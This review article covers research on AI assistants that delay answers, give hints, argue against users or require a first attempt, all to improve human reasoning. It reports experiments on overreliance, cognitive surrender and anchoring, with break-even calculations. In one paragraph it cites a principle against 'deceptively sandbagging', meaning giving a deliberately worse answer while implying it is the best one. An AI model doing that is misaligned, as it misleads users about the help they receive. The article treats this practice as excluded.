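# When AI Assistants That Withhold, Delay or Disagree Improve Human Reasoning

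## What counts as less responsive help and as better reasoning

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, draft text and recommend decisions. Most give a complete answer within seconds, and an assistant that always does this is *fully responsive*. Researchers have also built *less responsive* assistants, which deliberately give less than the direct answer, give it later, or give something else, in order to improve the user's reasoning. For example, a student who asks for the solution to an equation gets a hint, or a manager who asks which candidate to hire has to name a choice before seeing the recommendation.

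In some experiments, people who got less help from an assistant made fewer mistakes, or remembered more of their own work, than people who got all the help at once. This happened even though an assistant seems like a worse product when it withholds something the user wanted and it could have supplied. In other experiments, withholding help had no effect or did harm. The effect depends a good deal on what the assistant withholds and which result the researchers measure.

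### Five forms of less responsive help

The restraint takes five main forms, which real systems often combine:

- Delaying the answer. Someone asks which of two phone contracts is cheaper, and the chatbot waits thirty seconds before replying.
- Showing the answer only on request or after a first attempt. A tax program asks for the user's own estimate of the refund before it displays its figure.
- Giving hints or questions. A pupil wants the sum of two fractions, and the tutor asks what number both denominators divide into.
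- Arguing against the user. Someone has settled on a used car and asks for a second opinion, and the assistant sets out the best case for walking away. A person or system with this job is a devil's advocate, whether or not it holds the opposite view.
- Requiring planning first. Someone wants a wedding speech, and the assistant asks for the main points before it drafts a line.

Some of these forms are also cognitive forcing functions, meaning steps built into a decision that interrupt quick judgment. Software designers use the broader term "friction". *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) collects 73 friction designs from 24 papers and sorts most of them by mechanism: getting the user to contribute something, restricting access to content, or changing the system's output. The five forms fit this scheme fairly well. A delay restricts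 access, a required attempt or plan gets the user to contribute, and hints and counterarguments change the output.

A person who has to write something before getting help also has to wait for it, so the effects of thinking and waiting are easy to confuse. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate them with 398 online participants, most of whom had a chatbot while they wrote an essay on the four-day working week. One group got full drafting help only once their essay contained a position and a claim supporting it. Another group got the same help after the same elapsed time as a matched writer from the first group, whatever they had written by then. The writers who had to produce a position first sent more prompts than the matched-delay group. Afterwards, they were also quicker at checking AI-written passages for errors and spotted about as many. This suggests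 that the early work had an effect beyond that of the delay, but the matched-delay group was recruited later and separately, so participants were not randomly assigned between the two groups.

A refusal on safety grounds has a different purpose from less responsive help. A less responsive assistant withholds an answer so that the user does more of their own thinking to finish the task, whereas an assistant declines to explain how to build a weapon because its developer does not want the user to finish the task.

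Less responsive help also excludes poor answers from an assistant that appears to be doing its best. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a relevant passage from *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The passage says that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is not doing so, and should avoid "deceptively sandbagging", which means giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best available. An assistant can meet that standard by giving a hint that the user can recognise as a hint, but not by deliberately muddling its answer, even if doing so happens to make the user think harder.

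A lower-quality AI can have that effect too. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts from a formal model in which better AI gives people less reason to pay attention, so a stronger system can produce a worse joint result. Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI recommendations of differing quality. According to a summary by Harvard's D3 research institute, recruiters with the lower-quality AI were indeed less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically. But a lower-quality AI also gives worse advice, so the designs relevant here keep the AI's quality the same and change when or how its answer reaches the user.

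### What researchers measure

Researchers measure "better reasoning" in several ways. *Assisted performance* is how well a person does while the assistant is available, for instance the share of diagnoses they get right. *Unaided performance* is how well they do on later work without it. *Overreliance* means following AI advice when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Some researchers also test recall by asking people to reproduce what they wrote or read. Many ask users to rate how helpful, trustworthy or tiring the assistant was.

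The two reliance measures describe behavior. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole has overrelied, whatever that programmer feels about AI in general. Trust is separate from reliance, since people can distrust a system and still follow it to save time. Accuracy alone is also a poor guide to judgment, because someone who accepts every suggestion from a very good system will score well without judging anything. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in their review of 22 studies, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat telling good advice from bad, and acting on the difference, as a skill that needs its own measure.

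Suppose an assistant advises on 100 questions and is right on 90. A person who accepts every answer scores 90. Another person, whom the software pushes to question each answer, corrects six of the ten errors but also replaces nine correct answers with wrong ones, and scores 87. Overreliance has dropped from ten cases to four, so researchers who reported only overreliance would call this a success, even though the score is three points lower.

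Assisted and unaided performance can also diverge. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a 2026 study, found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they built from them. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish one-off errors from long-term dependence for a similar reason. A person may accept a single wrong answer without losing any skill, but may lose a skill after years of accepting answers, even if nearly all of them were correct.

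In Chen and Gero's own experiment, a design that improved one measure could worsen another or leave it unchanged. Each of 24 participants wrote eight short paragraphs: one alone, one with an ordinary chatbot, and six with chatbots that added some kind of friction. After a round of arithmetic to clear short-term memory, they wrote down what they could remember of their paragraphs, and the researchers scored their recall from 0 to 1. With the ordinary chatbot, the average score was 0.38. A chatbot that replied only with questions raised the average by 0.40, the largest gain of the six, but it also nearly doubled the writing time, from about three minutes to six, and participants reported a higher workload. One participant, who already knew what to argue and wanted supporting material, found the constant questioning frustrating. Another design, which made users write a tentative answer before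 the chatbot replied, strengthened their sense that the text was their own but did not improve recall.

The participants remembered most (0.88) when they wrote without AI, which also took less time on average than writing with any of the six friction designs. So a less responsive assistant can be better than an ordinary chatbot but worse than no chatbot, at least for paragraphs of 50 to 80 words. Many comparisons can't detect this because they don't include a condition without AI.

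Ratings need particular care. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), nearly all the software engineering students reported after each phase of a project that AI had helped them and their teams reach their goals or save time. But in focus groups, participants described giving up their judgment to the AI and feeling emotionally disconnected, which the closed survey questions had not captured.

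### Cognitive surrender

The experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) best show the problem these designs address. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, reasoning done outside the brain by an AI system, and distinguish two ways of using it. In *cognitive offloading*, a person hands over a limited task, as when using a calculator to multiply, but stays in charge of the reasoning. In *cognitive surrender*, the person adopts the AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny.

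Their three experiments covered 1,372 participants and 9,593 attempts at puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known item of the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short, confident explanation. The third experiment repeated this set-up with 450 people. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. In the third experiment, the figure for working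 alone comes from one puzzle that each person attempted without the chatbot.

| Share of puzzles solved | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, accuracy was about 25 points above the baseline when the AI was right and about 15 points below it when the AI was wrong. People opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time. Having the AI also raised their average confidence to 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those working alone. Confidence did not fall reliably among people who happened to receive more wrong answers.

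The 79.8% figure probably overstates how much thinking people gave up. It covers only the puzzles on which they chose to ask the chatbot, and these may well have been the ones they could not solve. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the mistake many people make on their own, so agreeing with it does not prove that someone had stopped reasoning. Shaw and Nave classify each case as surrender or offloading by the final answer, without observing the thinking behind it. The fall in accuracy is firmer evidence, because Shaw and Nave randomly selected which puzzles came with bad advice.

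With pay and feedback, people rejected 42.3% of wrong advice, up from 20.0%. But their accuracy on the puzzle without AI also rose a lot, so wrong advice still left them almost 19 points below what they managed alone. The experiment always combined pay with feedback, so their separate effects are unknown. In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit lowered accuracy generally, and accuracy still differed widely between good and bad advice. Across the three experiments, AI errors affected people more if they trusted AI more, and less if they had higher fluid intelligence or a higher *need for cognition*, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

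The chatbot in these experiments was designed to be wrong about half the time. Even so, people in the first experiment scored higher on average with it (about 51%, the mean of 71.0% and 31.5%) than alone (45.8%). If the AI had been right 95% of the time, and people had consulted and followed it just as often, the same figures would give an average of about 69%. Current models rarely miss puzzles like these unless someone instructs them to. We can therefore learn little from the experiments about how often people now end up worse off for asking, but more about what happens when the model is wrong. If Dell'Acqua is right about attention, people may check a more reliable system even less.

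In a follow-up, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), the AI advice was wrong even more often, nearly every time. The study asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined 44% of the time, while people with access to it declined 3% of the time. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying for correct answers and charging for wrong ones raised correct answers with AI to only 17%. The same caution applies to these results, because the researchers picked questions that their chosen model would get wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but were frequently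 correct on the others.

Neither team regards following AI as a mistake in itself. Deferring to AI is often sensible when it is more accurate than the person, and Shaw describes the puzzles as a clean demonstration rather than a complete map of everyday use in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026). Nave wants a system that helps people when it is right and does not harm them when it is wrong, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). Shaw advises people who want to protect a skill to form their own answer first and then use AI to challenge or refine it. This advice combines two of the five forms, a first attempt followed by an objection. Shaw and Nave did not test either form, because their chatbot gave its full answer, right or wrong, whenever anyone asked.

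## Why less help could improve reasoning, and when it should not

Shaw's advice to answer first and consult the AI afterwards could help for several reasons. Seeing an answer early may pull people's judgment towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Someone who copies the AI also no longer offers a separate opinion that might have caught an error. People tend to remember what they work out themselves, and they may give up sooner on hard problems once they expect instant answers. Anchoring and lost independence affect the decision at hand, while memory and expectations affect later work, so a design can help with one but not the other.

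### Anchoring on the AI's answer

A doctor who reads "pneumonia" on a screen before looking at the X-ray may look for signs of pneumonia and never consider heart failure. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) describes anchoring on AI advice as a process in which the AI's decision limits which alternatives the person explores. According to a review, *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024), anchoring can lower the joint performance of the person and the AI when the AI is wrong, but spending more time on the decision can weaken anchoring.

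In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, both alone and with an AI's estimate. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, which sometimes made them more accurate and sometimes less. In a statistical model of their final answers, their own estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

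Moving halfway toward the AI's answer can be reasonable. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, their average is a better guess than either. Anchoring does harm when people give the AI's answer more weight than it deserves. If people are anchoring, those who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's should accept fewer of its wrong answers.

### Keeping judgments independent

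Suppose three judges each get 70% of yes-or-no cases right, and their errors are unrelated. A majority vote gets 78.4% right. If two of the judges copy the third, the vote gets 70%.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much this kind of independence improves accuracy when one of the judges is an AI. The study used ten datasets with about 41,000 human judgments on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. In the usual procedure, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge the case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The researchers simulated the alternative by recombining judgments that people had made without AI. The alternative was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Some of this gain may be due to the second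 person, who had to break a tie in 22% to 49% of cases.

Surprisingly, the independent procedure was 11.9 points less accurate than the usual procedure when the AI was wrong. It was still more accurate overall because it was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time. In the usual procedure, people who disagreed with the AI mostly kept their own answer. They adopted correct advice only 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time.

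Shaw and Nave found almost the reverse. People who consulted the chatbot followed about 80% of its wrong answers. One likely reason for the difference is that many people in Berger and colleagues' datasets had their own view to defend. If so, asking users for a first attempt may partly replace anchoring on the AI's answer with anchoring on their own, which may lead them to reject good advice.

People can also lose independence without copying anyone, because they and the AI may rely on the same evidence. If a doctor and an AI both suspect an infection because of the same blood test, a doctor who treats the AI's opinion as new evidence counts the test twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this error, known as correlation neglect. In this model, when the person and the AI know mostly different things, the advice helps even people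 who make the error. When their information overlaps moderately, advice from a weak AI makes decisions worse, so it is better to withhold it until the AI improves. When the overlap is large, one of them should always decide alone, the person while the AI is weak and the AI once it is strong. If the AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, the AI alone eventually does best at every level of overlap.

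### Remembering what one works out

People remember words and answers better when they produce them than when they read them. This *generation effect* is one of several *desirable difficulties*, which slow people down during practice but help them retain more. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (2025) lists others, including spacing practice out, mixing topics and delaying feedback. It also cites research in which students in active classes learned more than other students but felt they had learned less.

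On this account, the benefit of less help appears later, possibly after a period of worse results. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers use delayed recall tasks and test whether people can apply what they learned to new tasks. In the proctored tests in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, students retained less once AI was available for practice, which fits the prediction.

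The difficulty also has to exercise what the person is trying to learn. A programming student who works out why a loop never ends is learning to program, but one who spends an hour installing software mostly isn't. *From Pilots to Practices* (2025), a review of generative AI in computer science teaching, makes this distinction and suggests that AI should remove unproductive struggle while keeping the task challenging. So a thirty-second wait should do little for memory unless the user spends it thinking about the problem.

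### Expecting instant answers

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people were more likely to give up on problems after losing access to an AI that had supplied answers on demand. The researchers suggest two explanations. If an AI solves every problem in seconds, people may come to expect problems to take less time, so working alone starts to feel like more effort. Each request for help would then make the next one more tempting. People may also miss the chance to discover what they can do alone, and so abandon problems they could have solved.

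Liu and colleagues measured how often participants gave up, but not what participants expected or how well they knew their own abilities, so both explanations are untested. Some participants may also have given up because they had practiced less on similar problems, which made the new ones harder.

Under the expectation account, a delay should help even if the user does nothing during it, because it stops instant answers from becoming normal, whereas under the memory account an idle wait should not help. Researchers could test this with a matched-delay group like the one Su and colleagues used, if the participants then worked without AI.

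### The break-even rule

Most of these benefits come with a cost, because a step that makes people question wrong advice will usually make them question some right advice too. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy. Suppose that a new step, such as a required first guess, adds *w* correct decisions per case when the AI is wrong and loses *r* correct decisions per case when the AI is right. The AI is wrong in a share 1 − *p* of cases, so the average change per case is:

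(1 − *p*)*w* − *pr*

This is positive when *w* is greater than *p*(*w* + *r*), so the step pays only if:

*p* < *w* / (*w* + *r*)

The right-hand side is the *break-even accuracy*. For the imaginary user from earlier who questioned 100 answers, *w* was 0.6 (six of ten errors corrected) and *r* was 0.1 (nine of 90 correct answers spoiled). The break-even accuracy is therefore 0.6/0.7, or about 86%, which is below the AI's 90%. With the same *w* and *r*, the result would vary with the AI's accuracy as follows:

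| AI accuracy | Errors corrected per 100 cases | Correct answers spoiled per 100 cases | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 18 | 7 | +11 |
| 80% | 12 | 8 | +4 |
| 90% | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| 99% | 0.6 | 9.9 | −9.3 |

As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil. At 90% accuracy, *w* has to be more than nine times *r* for the step to help, and at 99% it has to be more than 99 times *r*. The rule also leaves out the user's time, which further weakens the case for the step. But some errors matter more than others. If each corrected error matters three times as much as each spoiled answer, the break-even accuracy in the example rises from 86% to about 95%.

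Berger and colleagues' formula for the accuracy of people with AI advice shows what *w* and *r* depend on. It assumes that people change their minds only when they disagree with the AI, and that the person's errors are independent of the AI's. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone, and a step makes them 20 percentage points less likely to accept advice they disagree with, whether it is right or wrong. The step can prevent an error only when the person was right to begin with, so *w* is 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14. It can cause an error only when the person was wrong to begin with, so *r* is 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06. The break-even accuracy is therefore 0.14/0.20, or 70%, the same as the person's own accuracy.

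This holds for any starting accuracy. Under these assumptions, a step that makes people equally less likely to accept right and wrong advice helps only when they are more accurate than the AI, in which case they hardly need its advice. If the AI is more accurate, the step has to help people tell good advice from bad. If it cut acceptance of wrong advice by 20 points and of right advice by only five, it would help until the AI's accuracy reached about 90%.

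How often people follow an AI's recommendations is a poor measure of whether they can tell the correct ones from the incorrect ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows two-thirds of its recommendations. Their joint accuracy would be 100% if the person overrides only the AI's errors, but 33.3% if the person overrides only its correct answers.

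*w* and *r* may also change as the AI improves. If Dell'Acqua is right that people pay less attention to better systems, a step would have more inattention to undo, which would raise *w*. But people may find the remaining errors harder to recognise, which would lower *w*.

### Choosing when to hold back

An assistant can apply a step in some cases and not others. For example, a step might help on average only when the AI's accuracy is below 86%. If the AI is right 95% of the time overall but only 70% of the time when it reports low confidence, the step would help in the low-confidence cases and do harm on average in the rest. Choosing cases this way works only if the AI's confidence tracks its errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows, in a model and then in an experiment with visual judgments, that people can do better with a less accurate AI if its confidence is a better guide to when it is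 wrong.

Withholding advice can also keep people attentive. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, simulated a user who gradually stops listening to an AI that repeats what they already know. The user made 91% of decisions correctly when the AI advised mainly in unfamiliar situations, compared with 85% when it always advised and 77% when it never did. But the simulated AI never made a mistake, and the user was always right in familiar situations. When Steyvers and Mayer lowered the user's accuracy in familiar situations to 80%, the best policy was to give advice every time. They did not test the model on people, but *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports a large online experiment on pretrial release in which selective advice produced significantly more accurate predictions than constant advice.

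### Counting later work

A step that fails the break-even test may still be worthwhile if it leaves people better at working alone. Suppose someone does *m* tasks with an assistant and later *n* tasks without it. Compared with having no AI at all, full help adds *a* correct answers per assisted task and costs *u* per unaided one, so its total effect is *ma* − *nu*. Partial help, such as hints, adds *a′* and costs *u′*, for a total of *ma′* − *nu′*. Partial help does better when:

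*n*(*u* − *u′*) > *m*(*a* − *a′*)

The left side is what partial help saves on unaided work, and the right side is what it gives up on assisted work. With the illustrative values *a* = 0.20, *a′* = 0.12, *u* = 0.10 and *u′* = 0.02, partial help gives up 0.08 per assisted task and saves 0.08 per unaided task. It is therefore better overall when unaided tasks outnumber assisted ones.

With 100 assisted tasks and 50 unaided ones, full help produces 15 more correct answers overall than no AI, and partial help produces 11 more. With 200 unaided tasks instead, full help produces no net gain because its losses on unaided tasks cancel its benefits on assisted ones, while partial help still produces 8 more correct answers. Beyond 600 unaided tasks, partial help would also be worse than no AI.

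The two calculations can be combined, because the break-even formula gives how many correct answers a step loses on assisted work. In the example with a 90% accurate AI, the step lost 0.03 correct answers per assisted task. If it also preserved enough skill to save 0.01 correct answers per unaided task, it would increase the total number of correct answers once there were more than three unaided tasks for each assisted one.

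### The assistance dilemma

Teachers faced this problem long before chatbots. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who studied tutoring software called Cognitive Tutors, named it the *assistance dilemma*. A tutor must decide when to give students information and when to make them produce it themselves. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes this choice as central to the dispute between advocates of direct instruction and advocates of discovery. LearnLab expects neither approach to be best in every case, because the right level of help depends on the lesson's goal and on what the student already knows.

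Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, put the trade-off into an equation for how efficiently a student learns:

*L* = [*P* × *S*b + (1 − *P*) × *F*b] / [*P* × *S*c + (1 − *P*) × *F*c]

*P* is the student's chance of succeeding at a problem, *S*b and *F*b are the learning benefits of success and failure, and *S*c and *F*c are their costs, such as time. More help raises *P* but can reduce what the student learns from succeeding.

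Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pupil working alone solves 30% of problems, learning ten units in two minutes from each success and one unit in six minutes from each failure. The pupil then learns about 0.8 units a minute. If a hint raises the success rate to 80% but lowers the learning from each success to eight units, the rate rises to about 2.4. If reading the full solution takes a minute and teaches one unit, the rate is 1.0. Learning per minute rises and then falls as help increases, in the inverted U that Pavlik and Koedinger describe. They had a working model of this kind for how far apart to space practice. The mix of worked examples and problems is closer to the choice between answers and hints, but for that they thought only that a model might be possible.

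### A model of advice to someone who learns

In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) model an algorithm that chooses which information a person uses to make a prediction. In their main example, a doctor can use three medical tests whose results should have weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The doctor gives them weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15, badly overrating the most informative test.

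Leaving a test out adds the square of its true weight to the doctor's expected squared error, and using it adds the square of the gap between its true weight and the weight the doctor gives it. With all three tests, the error is 0.5² + 0² + 0.05² = 0.2525. Without the overrated test, it is 0.3² + 0² + 0.05² = 0.0925. So for a single patient, the algorithm should leave out the overrated test, even though it is the best of the three.

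Now suppose that the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. With all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for every later one. With only the two easier tests, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one, because the doctor never learns the third test's weight. By the third patient, the total error with the easier tests is 0.2725, compared with 0.2525 with all three, so teaching the doctor by including the third test is the better choice.

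Noti and colleagues prove that, in general, the algorithm should choose more informative tests when it gives more weight to future decisions or when the person learns faster. The weight on the future can also represent the chance that there will be another decision. With the figures in the doctor's case, teaching is the better choice once the chance of another patient exceeds 64%.

The algorithm in this model chooses what the doctor looks at and never gives an answer, so the model is only a rough guide to chatbots. The algorithm also has access to the true weights and, in most of the analysis, to exactly what the doctor believes. But teaching is worthwhile in the model even though the doctor always has the algorithm's help, because the final prediction depends on the doctor's own understanding. The case for teaching therefore applies both when people lose access to AI and when they have to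 interpret what it gives them.

### What theory cannot settle

The values of *w*, *r* and *u* cannot be derived. The value of *w* depends on whether people can recognise an error once they look for it, and *r* on how easily they talk themselves out of a correct answer. Both could differ between a tired nurse and a rested one using the same software. The value of *u* depends on how much skill people lose and for how long. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so their results don't show how long any loss lasts.

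An assistant may also find it hard to know how much work someone will later do without help. A tourist who wants a menu translated may never need to read the language alone, while a language student might soon have to do so in an exam. Even a task that a machine can always do may matter for later learning. Liu and colleagues point out that calculators handle fractions, but students who do not understand fractions will struggle with algebra. An assistant asked only to add two fractions usually cannot tell whether the user is checking a recipe or preparing for an algebra course.

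## Experiments that make people think before accepting AI advice

Experiments can provide the numbers needed to apply the break-even rule. Many of the methods researchers have tried for getting people to question AI advice come from medicine, where doctors used them to guard against diagnostic errors.

### From medical checklists to AI advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that diagnostic errors very often come from biases and from putting the facts together badly, rather than from a lack of knowledge. Medical schools can teach doctors about these biases, but doctors then have to remember the lesson on the ward. A cognitive forcing function is a step added at the moment of decision, such as a checklist, a diagnostic time-out (a pause to reconsider the diagnosis) or a rule that the doctor must exclude one alternative before settling on a diagnosis.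 According to the studies the paper cites, such steps improve diagnoses more than teaching about biases does.

The usual remedy for overreliance on AI advice had been to explain each recommendation so that people could notice faulty reasoning. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely think through each explanation. Instead, people follow or ignore the AI based on a general view of how good it is, and an explanation can make it look competent regardless of the explanation's content. So the researchers kept the explanations and added steps that might get people to think about them.

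### The meal experiment

Participants saw photographs of meals and, for each one, had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose the ingredient to remove from a list of about ten and its replacement from another list of about ten. Someone guessing at random would pick the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

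A simulated AI gave advice, and it recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second-most carbohydrates. With ordinary explained advice, people saw the suggestion at once, along with four possible replacements and figures for how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. Some also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs gave the same advice and explanation in other ways:

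- Advice on request. The suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button to see it.
- Decide, then update. Participants made both choices alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- A 30-second wait. A message said that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion appeared.

The researchers recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks, and analysed data from 199. They dropped 49 who kept choosing ingredients that were not on the plate, and 12 who had used only designs outside this comparison. Each person answered two sets of 12 scored questions, with a different design for each set. Some sets had no AI, for comparison. In the others, the AI's advice was wrong on three questions.

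| Share of correct answers | No AI | Ordinary explained advice | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Full task, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Full task, all cases | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, people with ordinary advice almost never found the right ingredient, while people without AI found it about half the time on the same questions. Forcing closed a little under half of that gap. People chose the AI's wrong ingredient in 48% of these cases with forcing, compared with 64% with ordinary advice. They made other mistakes about as often as people with ordinary advice did, so those who stopped following the AI mostly found the right answer.

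Forcing reduced one kind of error but made no significant difference to either score over all cases. People in every condition also did worse than the AI alone, whose suggested ingredients were right 75% of the time.

The researchers found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so the results do not show which is best. A wait may have worked as well as a required first answer, or the groups may have been too small to reveal a difference.

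### Estimating the break-even accuracy

These figures allow a rough estimate of the break-even accuracy, though Buçinca and colleagues did not make one. For finding the ingredient, the gain per case when the AI is wrong (*w*) is 0.27 − 0.08 = 0.19.

A quarter of the cases had wrong advice, so this gain alone should have raised the overall score by 0.25 × 0.19, or about 4.8 percentage points. The overall score rose by only one point, so forcing must have cost about 3.8 points in the three-quarters of cases where the AI was right. Dividing 0.0375 by 0.75 gives the loss per case, *r*, which is 0.05. In other words, people found the ingredient in about 72% of those cases with ordinary advice and 67% with forcing. The break-even accuracy is therefore:

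0.19 / (0.19 + 0.05) ≈ 79%

For the full task, *w* is 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06, which should have added 1.5 points overall. The score fell by two points, so forcing cost 3.5 points where the AI was right, and *r* is 0.035/0.75, or about 0.047. The break-even accuracy is:

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.047) ≈ 56%

The simulated AI's 75% lies between the two results, so on these estimates forcing was barely worthwhile for spotting the ingredient but not for the full task.

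Neither figure is precise, because the overall differences were not statistically significant. The break-even accuracy would be about 89% if forcing's true effect were to raise the ingredient score by three points instead of one, and about 65% if it were to lower the score by three points. Both effects are plausible, since each overall score has a standard error of about two points. The calculation also assumes that people would treat a better AI's advice the same way.

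*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also reports that cognitive forcing in this experiment reduced reliance on correct predictions as well as incorrect ones, so the loss on correct advice is not just an artefact of this arithmetic.

### Who gained most

Buçinca and colleagues gave participants a four-item questionnaire on need for cognition and split them at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing people to think first raised success on the full task from 2% to 11% among the higher scorers. Among the lower scorers, success rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Across all cases, forcing did not significantly improve either half's performance.

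The researchers worry that forcing could widen a gap, because the half with higher need for cognition already scored 44% overall on the full task and the other half 23%. But a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another do not prove that the gains differ. When the AI was wrong, both halves got much better at finding the ingredient, by 21 and 17 points. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, offers some support, describing a similar effect in a larger experiment on how sceptical people were of ChatGPT's answers.

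With ordinary advice, people high in need for cognition followed the AI's wrong ingredient suggestions more often than the others (77% of cases compared with 50%). This seems to conflict with Shaw and Nave's finding that AI errors affected such people less. However, people low in need for cognition found the right ingredient no more often than the others. They made more mistakes of their own, perhaps because they paid less attention to both the picture and the advice.

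### Explaining only part of the answer

Another way to make people think is to give them part of an explanation and leave them to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

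Plain explanations did better here than one would expect from Buçinca and colleagues' argument. The difference may lie in the tasks. People can easily check a proposed route when the length of each step is written out, but they can't tell from a flavour similarity figure that the AI has overlooked the rice. When a full explanation makes advice easier to check, withholding part of it loses some of that benefit.

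### Checking an AI's plan

Many assistants now show a plan before or alongside a long piece of work, so that users can check that it matches their request. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing functions help people notice errors in such plans. They asked 214 people to review AI output for five writing tasks, including an analysis of product reviews, a rewrite of council minutes and a summary of a news article. Each person saw the plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error: a flawed step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps.

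Participants first rated how ready the work was. They then did one of the following, depending on their group:

- No exercise (60 people). They clicked "Proceed".
- Assumptions (45 people). They picked a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed, from a list of options or in their own words.
- What if (50 people). They picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
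- Both exercises, one after the other (59 people).

Afterwards they rated the work again and wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether the feedback correctly identified the error or the lack of one.

The assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback and overrelied least, the what-if group did worst on both measures, and the differences between the two were significant. But neither group differed significantly from the people who only clicked "Proceed", so the results are better evidence that the assumptions exercise beats the what-if exercise than that either beats no exercise. The assumptions group changed its ratings significantly more often than the no-exercise group. This suggests that people reconsidered the work, but they could have replaced accurate ratings with inaccurate ones. Doing both exercises did not improve on the assumptions exercise alone, and people found it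 more mentally demanding.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found the opposite. The assumptions group had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback compared with the group that did no exercise (an odds ratio of 0.45). The adjusted analysis exactly reverses the order of all four groups. It also shows higher accuracy on the tasks that contained errors, where the raw scores were lower. This could be because the model counted inaccurate feedback as the outcome of interest. If so, the assumptions group would have had about 2.2 times the odds of giving accurate feedback. As reported, the two analyses conflict, and it would be unwise to rely much on either.

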